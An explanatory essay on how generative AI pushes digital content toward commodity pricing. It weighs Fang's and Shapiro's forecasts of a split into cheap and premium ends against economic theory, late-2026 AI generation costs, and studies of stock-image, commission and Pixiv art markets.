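# How generative AI turns digital content into a commodity, and whether the market will split into cheap and premium ends

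## How digital content earns money and why AI may split its market

Digital content is text, images, music and video stored as computer files. It is usually expensive to make but costs almost nothing to copy, and newspapers, record labels, photo agencies and film studios have built their businesses around that difference. Generative AI, software that produces new text, pictures, sound or video on request, makes the original cheap to produce as well. Some writers on the media business conclude that the market will split into a large cheap end and a small expensive end, with little left between them. The economics behind that forecast predates AI, and most of it predates the web.

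### First copies and further copies

Suppose an analyst puts $5,000 worth of work into a report on heat pumps. That is the first-copy cost, the cost of making a work before any copies are sold. The marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit, is almost zero because the analyst can email the file to each new customer. To recover the $5,000, the analyst needs $50 each from 100 customers, $5 each from 1,000, or ten cents each from 50,000. Charging only the marginal cost would recover none of it, however many people bought the report.

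Charging every reader the same price may not cover the cost of producing a document, even if the readers together value it at more than that. The economist Hal Varian's *Pricing Electronic Journals* (1996) gives the example of a document that costs $7 to produce and nothing to copy. If one reader would pay up to $5 and another up to $4, a price of $4 sells two copies and brings in $8. If the second reader would pay only $3, a price of $3 brings in $6 and a price of $5 brings in $5, so no single price covers the $7. The publisher can cover it only by charging the two readers different prices, such as $4.50 and $2.50. Book publishers do something similar when they sell the hardback first and the paperback later, to people who were willing to wait.

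Varian was writing about digital documents and already assumed that copying was free. Digital copies have been almost free for thirty years, and people still pay for newspapers, songs and software, so cheap copying alone can't explain the current threat to prices. Prices held up partly because first copies took time and money to make, which kept them scarce. It also helped that they differed from one another and that copyright protected them.

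Without copyright, as Landes and Posner (1989) describe in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*, a rival could buy one copy of a book and sell duplicates without having paid anyone to write it. Competition would push the price down to the cost of copying, and an author who foresaw this might never write the book. Uncertainty about which books will succeed makes the problem worse, since the copier can wait and copy only the successful ones. Copyright prevents such copying, but other books on the same subject still limit the price. They are good but imperfect substitutes (goods that buyers choose instead when they become cheaper or better), and the more competing works there are, the lower the demand for any one of them.

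Landes and Posner also listed obstacles to copying that protect an author even where no law does, and two of them look much weaker now than in 1989. One was that a copier who paraphrased had to pay for some writing. The other was that copying took time, so the original publisher had no competition from copies for a while. A chatbot can paraphrase an article in seconds for almost nothing. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the ideas, so a paraphrase that takes only the ideas may not infringe.

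### What AI makes cheaper

Inception Point AI, a podcast company, releases about 3,000 episodes a week at a cost of $1 each, according to Semafor's *AI podcast company releases 3,000 episodes a week* (2025). A trade article, *$1 Podcasts?*, reports that the company has four staff and claims a show may turn a profit with as few as 20 listeners, or about five cents a listener. At that rate, the heat-pump report would need 100,000 readers to break even. The $1 presumably leaves out salaries and the cost of building the system, so it is closer to a running cost than to the full cost of making a first copy, but spread over thousands of episodes, those extras can't add much to each one.

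AI can make a podcast episode almost for free, but not a feature film. Media analyst Doug Shapiro's *AI Use Cases in Hollywood* puts the production cost of the median big-budget film at about $200 million, roughly two-thirds of it labour. AI could remove much of that labour, but the computing also costs money. The head of Studio Meta-K, a Korean AI studio, told a festival in Taipei that the computing for a 100-minute film can already cost 500 million won (about $366,000), while AI companies are still selling below cost. According to *«Цифровая пленка» за миллионы*, Фильм Про's Russian report of the talk, the studio head calculated that a tenfold rise in prices would bring this to $3.66 million, about the whole budget of an average Asian film.

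Creators can profit from switching to AI even if its work is worse than human work. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026) models creators on a platform who can make an item themselves at cost c and quality 1, or use AI at cost δc and quality v. Here δ is between 0 and 1, and v can be below or above 1. If earnings are proportional to quality, a creator who would earn R from the human version earns vR from the AI version. Switching is then profitable when the lost earnings, (1 − v)R, are smaller than the saved cost, (1 − δ)c. For example, if the report that costs $5,000 to make earns $8,000 and AI cuts its cost to $500, the analyst makes more profit with AI as long as the AI version keeps more than about 44% of the quality. This assumes R stays the same, which it probably won't if every analyst switches.

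AI also lowers the cost of adapting a finished work, such as by translating it, shortening it, or turning it into a chart or an audio digest. *Claude's ability to remix 'liquid content' is 'serious challenge for news media'* (Tobitt, 2026) reports an example from Nic Newman of the Reuters Institute, a research centre on journalism. Newman asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the British heatwaves, and it produced questions and answers, graphs that the reader could filter by region of the world, and the official weather warnings. A newsroom would once have needed a reporter and a graphics desk for that. Shuwei Fang, a fellow at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, uses the term "liquid content" for information that AI can instantly recast into any format.

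These cheap originals and recastings depend on expensive originals, because AI companies train their models on human work and their chatbots draw on it for answers. If readers mostly switch to the AI version, people have less reason to make the human one. *Market Design for AI* (2026) starts from this problem and models a market in which AI firms pay creators for content. In the model, the firms' buying power leads them to pay too little, and original work suffers a penalty where ordinary economics would predict a premium for scarcity. This is only a model's result, but it is a reason not to assume that rare work will earn well.

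### Who pays, and for what

Digital content earns money in four main ways. The simplest is a sale, where a customer buys one report, photograph or album. With a subscription, the customer pays for access to whatever the publisher offers for a month or a year. Content funded by advertising is free to the audience, and companies pay to advertise to them. Under pooled revenue, which music streaming services such as Spotify use, the service combines subscribers' payments and divides them among works in proportion to their plays.

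Cheap supply reduces earnings differently in each case, and it has to lower the price only when content is sold outright. In a subscription pool, average earnings can fall while the price stays the same. If subscribers pay in $1 million one month and the catalogue holds 10,000 songs, each song earns $100 on average. If the catalogue doubles without adding subscribers, the average falls to $50.

Subscriptions depend on how much better the paid version is than the nearest free one. Varian observed that members of a learned society paid for their own copies of its journal partly because walking to the library was a nuisance, and he expected some to cancel once the library put the journal on the campus network. To widen the gap again, he suggested adding extras that members would value and library users would not. AI summaries could weaken newspaper subscriptions in the same way, by giving readers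 a convenient free alternative to the articles.

Advertising pays for most of the web. Shapiro estimates in *Trust is the New Oil* that digital advertising totals about $750 billion a year, 70% of all advertising spending. That spending follows the time people give to media, which has little room to grow. American adults already spend over three-quarters of their waking hours with media, according to Shapiro's *Media Mental Model* (last revised June 2026). More articles therefore mean more competition for the same hours, and a reader who gets the answer from a chatbot may never see the publisher's advertisements.

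### The argument in five premises

Put together from the people who make it, the case for a split market runs like this:

1. AI makes much content almost free to produce.
2. Where buyers see close substitutes, price falls toward cost. Content becomes a commodity, a good whose suppliers buyers treat as interchangeable, so that they choose on price alone. Newman expects this of general news.
3. Some content stays different enough to keep a premium, selling well above the price of the nearest AI-made alternative.
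4. What lies between loses to both ends. "Between" may refer to works of middling quality, to mid-priced offers, to mid-sized publishers or to creators with middling incomes.
5. Value moves to scarce complements, goods that are worth more when another good is cheap or plentiful, as concerts are to recorded songs. The chief candidates are access (a continuing right to people, a community, an event or a bundle) and real-time services, which supply information or checking as events happen and lose their worth quickly with delay.

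The premises don't all follow from one another. Production could become cheap and a premium tier could survive while mid-priced content still sells well, so the argument needs a separate reason for the middle to disappear. Access and real-time services could also gain value without the market splitting. And the first premise can be false for one kind of content, such as feature films, while the argument holds for another.

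### Fang on news

Fang applies the argument to journalism in *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI*, which describes four shifts, each leading to the next. First, information goes from scarce to abundant. Second, people can't cope with the abundance, so the main audience becomes AI intermediaries (chatbots, AI search pages and agents), which read the sources and write their own answers to people's questions. Third, information becomes liquid, meaning it is no longer tied to a format such as an article or bulletin, because machine readers don't need one. Fourth, the intermediaries learn what people want to find out from the questions they ask. Advertisers value this more than a record of clicks, and publishers never see it.

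The split comes with the third of these changes, when packaging stops mattering. Fang calls the result a barbell, a market with much of its business at the cheap and premium ends and little between. In her essay *Beyond the Artifact*, she puts the *Financial Times*, the *New York Times* and successful newsletter writers at the premium end. At the cheap end she puts Bloomberg, Reuters, Google's NotebookLM and the AI search company Perplexity, which work at huge scale on thin margins. Bloomberg is an odd choice, since it sells its financial terminals at a very high price. Most newsrooms sit in the middle, and Fang expects them either to move up or to go under. She doesn't think the premium end is safe either, because if publishers crowd into it, the less distinctive ones will be forced out.

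Fang writes that if production costs drop 80% and revenue per piece drops 90%, publishers need ten times the volume just to break even. Ten times the volume would restore the old revenue, but publishers could still lose money. An article that used to cost $100 and earn $120 would now cost $20 and earn $12, so the publisher would lose $8 on each article and $80 on ten. Volume helps only if costs don't grow with the number of articles, or if each article used to earn more than twice what it cost. The 80% and 90% are illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

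According to Fang, the lasting value lies in the work behind the article, which is detecting news, verifying it and making sense of it. She argues in the Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* that an exclusive is worth a great deal when it is published, then becomes a commodity as machines absorb it. Landes and Posner described this head start, but it is now very short. That gives publishers a reason to sell the detecting and checking as a service instead of waiting for readers to buy the finished article.

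### Shapiro on media at large

Shapiro's *What If All Media is Marketing?* covers film, television, music and games as well as news, and focuses more on AI making content cheaper to create than on AI making existing content cheaper to recast. Shapiro asks what happens if AI cuts creation costs over five to ten years as much as the internet cut distribution costs. Drawing on other markets, including food, share trading, digital photography and personal computers, he concludes that barriers to entry would fall, supply would explode, buyers would become more sensitive to price, prices would fall toward marginal cost, and profit would move to scarce complements. Most content would then become a way of attracting customers for something else, as recorded music already promotes concerts and free mobile games sell status.

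This argument is only as strong as its analogy between digital content and share trading, and songs are less interchangeable than share trades carried out by different brokers. A listener who wants one song may not accept another at any price. Shapiro lists how far audiences will accept AI-made work among the unknowns, and he thinks it will matter more than how good the technology gets.

Shapiro also uses the barbell differently from Fang. *The Advertising Barbell* (2025) applies it to advertising and to whole industries such as retail, where Amazon and Walmart prosper at one end and boutiques at the other, while department stores suffer. For media he more often describes popularity, with a few enormous hits, a shrinking group of moderate successes and an endless tail of works that hardly anyone sees. The middle consists of publishers in Fang's account, but of works and the people who make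 them in Shapiro's account of media, so a mid-sized publisher with one hit could fail under hers and still survive under his.

The sharpest disagreement is over the size of the market. Shapiro calls media mostly a zero-sum game and expects AI to redistribute a roughly fixed total. He allows that devoted fans may pay more and that new kinds of AI experience may help, but not enough to change the total in the near term. Fang thinks the market for trustworthy information may grow. AI could explain documents such as municipal budgets and public health studies, which many people can already download but very few can understand. It could also make it affordable to cover subjects and languages that never justified a reporter. In Splice Media's *AI is your newest audience*, she adds that software also uses information, and that a person's AI agents could process 10,000 sources where the person might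 look at ten.

Both could be right, because they are counting different things. Shapiro counts hours and the money that follows them, while Fang counts needs. Her evidence is that 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, with nearly a third of conversations seeking practical guidance. That shows a large demand for answers, but not that anybody will pay a news organisation to supply them. An agent that reads 10,000 sources without paying adds nothing to their income. Fang concedes that some of the new demand replaces ordinary news reading, and that established firms rarely capture the growth when an information revolution reshapes a market.

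## When content becomes a commodity

Fang and Doug Shapiro both expect most content to become a commodity, and most of their other predictions depend on this. A good becomes a commodity when buyers treat its suppliers as interchangeable and choose on price alone. Wheat is a commodity because millers don't care which farm grew it.

Marketing researchers treat commoditization as a matter of degree. In *Measuring Product Commoditization*, Wagner, Sepúlveda Simon and Enke score products with a questionnaire on brand importance, ease of switching, buyers' price sensitivity and similarity to competing products. Reimann, Schilke and Thomas (2010), in *Toward an Understanding of Industry Commoditization*, describe whole industries in similar terms, but with growing stability in place of brand importance. By the questionnaire's measures, a news agency's report of an election result is close to a commodity,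 while a famous columnist's view of the result is far from one. The stability measure fits AI-made content poorly because little about that market is stable yet.

The buyer's view is the one that counts, and sellers can misjudge it. When Microsoft used the Funk & Wagnalls encyclopedia to make Encarta, a cheap encyclopedia on disc, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had a 200-year reputation and cost $1,600 a set. Britannica responded with an online subscription at $2,000 a year. Its sales fell by 83% between 1990 and 1996, and it ended up selling its own disc for $70 to $125. Britannica had good reason to think its encyclopedia was better, but many buyers thought Encarta was good enough. The figures come from *Pricing Information* (1998), lecture slides that accompany *Information Rules*, a book by Varian and the economist Carl Shapiro (not Doug Shapiro).

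### What commoditisation is not

A product is a commodity when one seller's version is interchangeable with another's, whatever the price. An ounce of gold costs thousands of dollars and is a perfect commodity. An Agatha Christie novel may sell for 99 cents, but it isn't a commodity, because no other author's novel is the same book.

Abundance alone doesn't make content a commodity. Listeners had millions of songs to choose from before generative AI, and they still had favourites. Having more works available makes it more likely that a buyer will find a close substitute, but doesn't guarantee it. Prices and spending can also fall without works becoming more alike. Doug Shapiro recalls that people spent less on recorded music once iTunes let them buy single songs instead of albums. The songs were no more alike than before, but buyers had stopped paying for the tracks they didn't want.

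A zero price also doesn't show that readers see the content as interchangeable. Zamith's *Commodification of News* describes news organisations as selling two products, journalism and the audience's attention. The journalism can be free and still unlike anything else on the web. Zamith uses "commodification" to mean treating news as a thing to sell for profit, which is different from commoditisation. An exclusive investigation behind a paywall is commodified in this sense, but it is far from interchangeable with other content.

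Dilution is different from commoditization. It occurs when the number of works grows faster than the money spent on them, so revenue per work falls. This can happen to songs in a subscription pool even if every listener stays attached to particular songs.

### How identical goods end up priced at cost

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand explained in 1883 how competition between only two sellers can drive the price of a product down to the cost of making one more copy. Suppose two companies sell the same telephone directory on disc, and each extra disc costs $2 to press and post. Both charge $100 and share the customers equally. If one company drops its price to $99, it earns a dollar less on each disc but takes all the other's customers, which nearly doubles its profit. The other company then has the same reason to charge $98. Each further cut is profitable for the company that makes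 it, as long as the price stays above $2. At $2 neither company can gain by changing its price, because it would lose money on every disc at a lower price and sell none at a higher one.

*Pricing Information* describes something close to this happening with real directories. In 1986 the phone company Nynex charged $10,000 for a disc of its New York directory. Then ProCD and Digital Directory Assistance entered the market, relying on Chinese workers who typed in listings for $3.50 a day. The new discs started at about $200, and competition forced the price down to marginal cost. Copyright was little help to Nynex, since names and numbers are facts.

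Ordinary publishers can't survive at that price, because it covers the cost of the disc but not of compiling the directory. *Pricing Information* therefore concludes that perfect competition can't last in information markets. They end up with a dominant seller, sellers whose products differ, or some mixture of the two.

The outcome is also different when sellers have different costs. Suppose an illustrator can't afford to take a job for less than $300, and one company can produce an equally acceptable AI picture for ten cents. That company can charge $299 and take every job. The price falls to ten cents only when a second company with the same low costs starts competing for the work. Buyers therefore get the savings from AI only when sellers who use it compete with each other.

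### Which of the conditions AI brings about

Bertrand's result holds when buyers see the goods as interchangeable, new sellers can enter freely, each seller can serve everyone who comes, and buyers know what each seller offers and charges.

AI changes production capacity the most. An illustrator who can finish five pictures a week can't take all of a rival's customers by undercutting, so she has little reason to cut her price as low as possible. A company that generates pictures with AI can serve almost any number of customers by renting more computing power.

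Generative AI also makes it easier to enter the market. In theory, two sellers are enough to push price down to cost, but two sellers who compete month after month may learn not to undercut each other. A stream of newcomers makes that hard to sustain. Newcomers also start with nearly equal costs, because anyone can rent the same AI models at the same published prices. They still have to build an audience, though, and listeners have to find a new podcast among all the others.

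It is less clear whether buyers become better informed. An AI agent can compare the contents and prices of many sellers in seconds. But a person choosing among hundreds of AI-written guides to Lisbon has a harder time than before, because the guides all look competent and some are wrong. That person may well pay more for a familiar name, so an abundance of cheap content can weaken price competition.

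The forecast of a split market depends mostly on content becoming interchangeable, which AI achieves only in part. AI removes differences in wording, length, language and format. A reader who used to pay for one magazine because it explained things briefly can now get a brief explanation of what is in any magazine. Works still differ in who made them, whether they are accurate and whether a particular reader loves them. AI can also add differences, since making a version for one person costs very little.

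### Three routes to the same result

AI can make content interchangeable by producing new works that compete with existing ones. A dental practice that once bought a stock photograph of a smiling patient can now generate one. The photograph is as good as before, but the buyer has a cheap substitute. Copyright won't help the photographer much if the generated picture doesn't resemble the original. Researchers have measured the effect on prices most directly in image markets.

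AI can also recast existing work. *Beyond the Artifact* gives the example of ChatGPT turning a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into a children's story or a policy brief. This commoditises the presentation but not the original reporting, at least at first. Anyone can then supply summaries, explainers and translated editions. Tobitt quotes one of Newman's slides, "AI can do what journalists do quicker and better", a claim that is believable for this kind of work. According to Newman, publishers see their own future in original and distinctive content.

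*Liquid content*, by FT Strategies, the *Financial Times*'s consulting arm, uses a stricter idea of recasting. It classes a summary or chatbot layered on top of an article as AI added to finished content, because the original reporting hasn't itself become fluid. The distinction is useful to a publisher planning its systems but makes little difference to price, because a reader who is happy with the summary won't pay for the article either way.

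Finally, an AI intermediary can answer a question so fully that no one visits the original. The AI company then chooses between competing articles, because readers never see them. If twenty outlets report the same interest-rate decision, any of them will do as a source, so an outlet that demanded a licence fee would lose out to the other nineteen. An outlet with an exclusive story can ask for a fee, at least until others repeat it. Bertrand's price war is then between publishers, with the AI company as the customer, and many publishers may not know they are in it.

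Most of the content on this last route was already free to read, so its price can't fall. Commoditisation instead reduces visits and advertising income, so consumer prices alone don't show its effect. Suppose a recipe site gets 100,000 visits a month and earns $10 in advertising for every 1,000, or $1,000 in total. If 30% of its visitors start getting their recipes from a chatbot, the site earns $700. If advertisers also have more places to go and offer only $8 per 1,000 visits, it earns $560.

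### What generating content costs in late 2026

Copying a finished file costs almost nothing, but every new AI output uses some computing. AI content made on request therefore has a running cost, which sets a minimum price for it.

AI companies charge developers by the token, a small chunk of text. By Google Cloud's rule of thumb, a token is about four characters, so an 800-word article is roughly 1,200 tokens. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists a million output tokens at $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, and $10 for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Google charges $3.75 for the same number from Gemini 3.7 Flash.

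Generating the text is the small part of the bill. Developers also pay for the material a model reads and the reasoning it does before it answers. The second row of the table includes 24,000 tokens of sources (about twenty articles) and 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

| Item | Cost at list prices, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 800-word article, final text only | 0.5 cents (Gemini 3.7 Flash) to 5 cents (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
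| The same article, including sources and reasoning | 6 cents (Gemini 3.7 Flash) to 64 cents (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| One image of about a megapixel | 3.4 to 13.4 cents, depending on the Google model |
| One minute of 720p video | About $6 (Google's Gemini Omni Flash) |

Video costs the most to generate, though it has become much cheaper. Google's earlier Veo 2 model cost 50 cents a second, or $30 a minute, according to Tech.co's *Google's New AI Video Model Veo 2 Costs 50 Cents a Second*. The article put the cost of a two-hour film at $3,600, but only if the film-maker used the first draft. Discarded clips add to the cost, so at current prices someone who generates ten clips for every one they keep pays about $60 for a usable minute.

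These are the prices developers pay, which may be higher or lower than the AI companies' computing costs. Gemini 3.7 Flash will double in price on 1 January 2027, when an introductory offer ends, while OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra. For text, though, the main cost is now labour. An editor on $30 an hour who spends ten minutes checking the article costs $5, about eight times as much as the most expensive version in the table.

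One advantage of traditional publishing is its low running cost. OpenAI charges developers a cent for each web search, plus a charge for the text that the model reads and writes. Answering a million readers separately, with one search each, would cost a developer at least $10,000, while sending them all a stored article costs almost nothing. The recipe site earned a cent per reader in advertising, so a chatbot that paid these prices and relied on similar advertising would struggle to make any money. AI companies pay less than list price for their own computing and can store answers to common questions, but they would still find it hard to match the low cost per reader of a popular article.

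A seller who generates content to order also avoids the trap that caught the directory publishers. This seller has hardly any first-copy cost, because the company that trained the model bears the big upfront expense. A price slightly above the running cost therefore covers nearly everything, so a commodity market in AI-made pictures can last, with many small sellers, where a market in identical directories could not.

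### Four hard cases

Two weather summaries for the same town on the same day are about as close to a commodity as writing gets. Both draw on the same public forecast, which AI can turn into sentences for less than a cent. Readers may still open one app out of habit, which lets it sell more advertising, but most would leave if it started charging. Forecasts themselves are less interchangeable because some are more accurate, and a shipping company might pay well for one that was right more often.

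A reader who loves a series of novels wants the next book by that author. AI-written novels in the same genre are no substitute, so there is no reason for the book's price to change. The author may still lose something if fans read cheap AI novels while they wait and get used to them. Unknown writers in the same genre suffer most, because readers have no attachment to their books and AI novels are direct substitutes. Two novels sold at the same price can therefore differ greatly in how close they are to being commodities.

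Fang argues that a scoop is valuable at first and then becomes a commodity, but only the fact in it becomes interchangeable. Zamith notes that competitors can quickly repackage news, and after an hour most readers can get the fact anywhere, though the outlet keeps its record of finding such facts. Fang also describes a breakfast in San Francisco where the founders of AI start-ups still wanted a feature in TechCrunch or a profile in the *Wall Street Journal*. They wanted the legitimacy, which a chatbot repeating the same facts couldn't give them. This is a single anecdote, and people who want coverage aren't the same as people who will pay to read it.

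A custom AI illustration can be unique and still be a commodity, because a product is a commodity when its suppliers are interchangeable. Suppose a village newsletter needs a picture of a badger in a judge's wig. Nobody else has the exact picture the editor ends up with, but several AI services could have made an equally acceptable one for a few cents. The picture stops being a commodity if the editor wants a particular illustrator's style, or needs a person with a good eye to get a usable result out of the software.

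### Whether volume can make up for lower prices

A publisher at the cheap end may hope to make up for earning less on each piece by publishing more. In Fang's figures, costs per piece fall 80%, revenue per piece falls 90%, and volume rises tenfold. Total revenue would then stay the same while total costs doubled, so the publisher would match its old profit only if a piece cost nothing to make.

A piece that used to earn $100 and cost $40 now earns $10 and costs $8. Its profit has fallen from $60 to $2, so the publisher needs thirty times the volume to make the same total. That money usually pays for the office, the lawyers and the staff who don't write.

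In general, if a piece used to earn *r* and cost *c*, it now makes a profit of 0.1*r* − 0.2*c*, which is positive only if the old cost was under half the old revenue. Replacing the profit on one old piece takes (*r* − *c*) / (0.1*r* − 0.2*c*) new pieces.

| Old cost, per $100 of revenue | Old profit | New profit per piece | Volume needed for the old profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $10 | 10 times |
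| $20 | $80 | $6 | About 13 times |
| $40 | $60 | $2 | 30 times |
| $50 | $50 | $0 | No volume is enough |
| $80 | $20 | −$6 | More volume adds to the loss |

The cut-off of one half is the share of revenue that remains (10%) divided by the share of cost that remains (20%), using Fang's percentages. If costs fell by 95% instead, the cut-off would be two (10% divided by 5%), and every piece that used to make a profit would still make one. The outcome therefore depends on whether a publisher's costs can fall as far as its revenue, which will be harder for a newsroom that still pays people to report and check than for a start-up that doesn't.

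The extra pieces also have to attract readers without lowering revenue per piece any further, and Fang herself warns that more content in an oversupplied market speeds up commoditisation. If the new supply pushes revenue per piece from $10 to $7, the newsroom whose piece now costs $8 loses a dollar on each one. A competitor who pays 64 cents for an AI-written article still makes more than $6, and so has reason to produce more.

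A publisher can also increase volume by selling the same piece to more people. *Pricing Information* recommends this to anyone stuck in a commodity business and gives Reuters and the television series *Baywatch* as examples, since both could sell one product to many buyers. If an article that used to cost $80 to produce now costs $16, selling it to ten customers at $10 each would bring in the same $100 as before and leave the publisher with $84 instead of $20. But each customer has to be willing to pay for something that the other nine also have and that an AI intermediary may be giving away.

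## What happened to prices and artists in image markets

DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, which generate pictures from text, came out in 2022, some months before ChatGPT. Image sellers have therefore faced generative AI for longer than most, and researchers have tracked how they fared on several websites. These studies are the best test so far of whether prices fall toward cost once AI supplies a close substitute.

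Nearly all of this research uses difference-in-differences. Researchers compare how much things changed for sellers whom AI affected strongly and for similar sellers whom it barely affected. If uploads fell 15% in the first group and 5% in the second, they attribute the extra 10 percentage points to AI. The estimate is wrong if AI also changed the comparison group, for example because customers switched to those sellers.

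### Stock images

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest stock-image sites. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. The site still refused AI images of real brands because of copyright, so Goldberg and Lam could compare about 1,450 ordinary search keywords, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks. The keywords covered 3.3 million images by 62,000 artists.

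The figures have changed since that version. The latest are in Kellogg School of Management's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), which announced a talk Goldberg gave in May 2026.

| Change after the site admitted AI images | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Image quality, as a model estimates it | +10% | +2% |

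At these rates, a keyword that used to sell 100 images a month now sells 182, of which 72 are human-made and 110 AI-made. So 28 of the AI sales replace human ones and the other 82 are new.

AI images can create new sales because a buyer needs a picture that fits. A journalist writing about petrol prices might want a frustrated woman filling up a blue car. Before AI, the site may have had nothing close, and the journalist went without. Now somebody has generated that picture, and the journalist can buy it without any photographer losing a sale. But a colleague who would have settled for an ordinary photograph of a petrol pump may also pick an AI image, and then a photographer does lose a sale. Because these are different buyers, the market as a whole can grow a great deal while sales of human work shrink.

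More sales don't necessarily mean more money, though. Customers pay for a monthly plan that covers a set number of images, so someone who used to download six of their ten images and now downloads nine still pays the same.

The site charges the same price for every image and kept that policy when AI arrived, so prices could not fall toward cost. Competition instead lowered the odds of selling. In the 2025 version, the share of new human-made images that sold fell by 5.6 percentage points, from about a third. Artists get 33% of what a customer pays for an image, or $1 if a $30 plan covers ten images. At that rate, the average income from an upload would fall from 33 cents to about 28, a pay cut of a sixth.

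The artists who gave up seem to have been the less successful ones. In *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025), Goldberg describes the result as what competition should do: "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave." The 2026 figures roughly fit this. Sales of human-made images fell by about the same proportion as the number of artists making them, so the remaining artists sold about as many images each as before, though they uploaded about a fifth more to do so.

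The evidence on quality is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured quality using a model trained on images from before the AI period to predict which would sell. An AI image in a style that sold well in 2022 scores highly even if thousands like it are now on sale. This matters because, according to the 2026 abstract, AI images cluster heavily, with many sellers offering much the same thing, while human artists have moved into niches. The sellers with the most interchangeable work may therefore be those using AI. But niches aren't always safe, since in the 2025 version AI took over almost all production in some of the smallest keywords.

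Some artists evidently left because of the announcement itself, before they faced any competition from AI images on the site. Uploads of human-made images fell about 14% in the six months between the announcement and the policy taking effect. If some of these artists moved to brand keywords, where AI images were still barred, the comparison would exaggerate the damage.

### Anime portraits made to order

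Prices can move freely on Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers commission pictures. A customer posts a description and a budget range, such as 50 to 200 yuan, and chooses among the artists who offer to do it. In October 2022, hackers stole an image model from the American company NovelAI and put it online, letting anyone generate anime pictures for free. China had no image generator of its own then and foreign ones were hard to reach, so the leak brought AI to Chinese artists almost overnight.

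Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, used the leak as a natural experiment. Using data from January 2022 to February 2023, they compared orders for *tachie*, full-length standing portraits of anime characters, with orders for wallpaper, which they thought the model couldn't do well. They report that the average price of a *tachie* fell 64%, while orders rose 121% and revenue 56%.

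Those three figures are coefficients from a regression on logarithms, which are close to percentage changes only when the changes are small. After conversion, they show that the price fell about 47%, orders rose about 235% and revenue rose about 76%. The original figures can't all be percentages, because a 64% fall in price and a 121% rise in orders would reduce revenue by a fifth.

Even the 47% is hard to interpret, because the "price" is the bottom of the budget range that customers posted, averaged over all orders. This average can fall without any customer offering less. If ten customers offer 1,000 yuan each and twenty newcomers then offer 400, the average drops from 1,000 to 600, though the original ten still offer 1,000. Something like this probably happened. Budgets for commercial orders, where the customer wants the right to use the picture in business, fell only about 9%, while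 budgets for personal orders, which supplied most of the growth, fell about 63%. Many of the new customers may never have commissioned a picture before.

Zhang and colleagues also found that artists who had joined the site before the leak won 97% of the orders that artists completed after it. Newcomers won only 3%, although they had the same free model. The researchers suggest this is because customers ask for small changes, which the AI of the time couldn't make by itself. The data don't show which artists used the AI.

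The price also stayed far above the cost of generating a picture. Across both categories, the lowest weekly average budget was about 335 yuan ($48), while the leaked model could draw an anime character for free. Customers were still paying for a person's time, and perhaps for someone who would keep revising until the picture was right.

This early result compares one category that AI affected with only one other. Anything else that changed *tachie* orders that autumn would be counted as an effect of AI, and statistical tests can't rule that out with only two categories. The data also end less than five months after the leak. Image models have improved a great deal since then, so the 97% is weak evidence of who would win those orders in 2026.

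### Illustrations and comics on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese site where people post anime and manga art that anyone can view for free. Artists earn money from it indirectly, by selling subscriptions to extra work, taking commissions or selling printed books. In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee (2026) therefore measured how often artists posted and how many viewers bookmarked each post.

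One study compared illustrators with comic artists before and after NovelAI launched its image generator on 3 October 2022, three days before the model leaked online. In November, AI made about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics. A comic has to keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel, and the model often changed them from one picture to the next.

Fewer than 0.5% of established artists switched to AI. Most of the AI images came from newcomers, who posted about 15 pictures a month, while established illustrators averaged fewer than two. After the launch, illustrators posted 10.1% less than if they had followed the same trend as comic artists. The drop was 14.3% for those who used their posts to sell something. Bookmarks per illustration fell by around 30%.

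In the first three months after posting, AI illustrations received about 63 bookmarks a month and human-made ones about 75. These are simple averages, but they suggest that many viewers were content with either.

The losses also varied by subject. Most illustrations on Pixiv are fan art of characters from franchises such as Pokémon or Genshin Impact, and some franchises received far more AI images than others. Kim and colleagues scored each franchise by dividing the monthly number of AI posts after the launch by the monthly number of illustrations before it. They estimate that a franchise with a score of 0.3 lost about 30% more of its bookmarks per post than one with no AI images. It also lost about 4% more of its uploads, though this link is weaker and could be due to chance.

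Fan art is easy to replace because the franchise supplies much of what viewers want. Someone looking for pictures of Pikachu has thousands of artists to choose from, and AI adds thousands more pictures. An artist's style still matters somewhat, but a viewer who searches by character may never notice whose it is. The illustrators most exposed to AI seem to have understood this, since they cut back on the tags that AI users favoured and started drawing characters from more franchises.

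It is less clear why comics held up. One possibility is that image models couldn't draw the same character consistently, in which case comics are safe only until models can. The other is that readers get attached to a story and want its next chapter, which no other comic can replace. The Pixiv data can't distinguish between these explanations, because in 2022 the technical obstacle was enough by itself to keep AI out of comics.

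Viewers who got tired of AI illustrations may have turned to comics, which would make the gap between the two larger than the harm to illustrators. The data also end in March 2023 and measure bookmarks rather than income.

Artists may also stop posting for reasons other than lost attention. DeviantArt, an American art site, introduced its own image generator in November 2022 and by default allowed AI to train on its users' work. Lin, in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found that digital artists there went on to publish 21% fewer works than artists who make physical crafts. Some of the digital artists may have been keeping their work out of the training data. Kim and colleagues think this figure is higher than theirs partly because Lin studied popular artists.

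### Which artists lost income

If the market splits into cheap and premium ends, artists with middling incomes should be hurt most. The evidence from the websites above is mixed. The weakest sellers left the stock-image site, while on Pixiv the busiest 1% of illustrators cut their posting most, by about 15%, and the less active half posted about 7% more. But the illustrators who post the most don't necessarily earn the most, so testing this prediction would require data on income.

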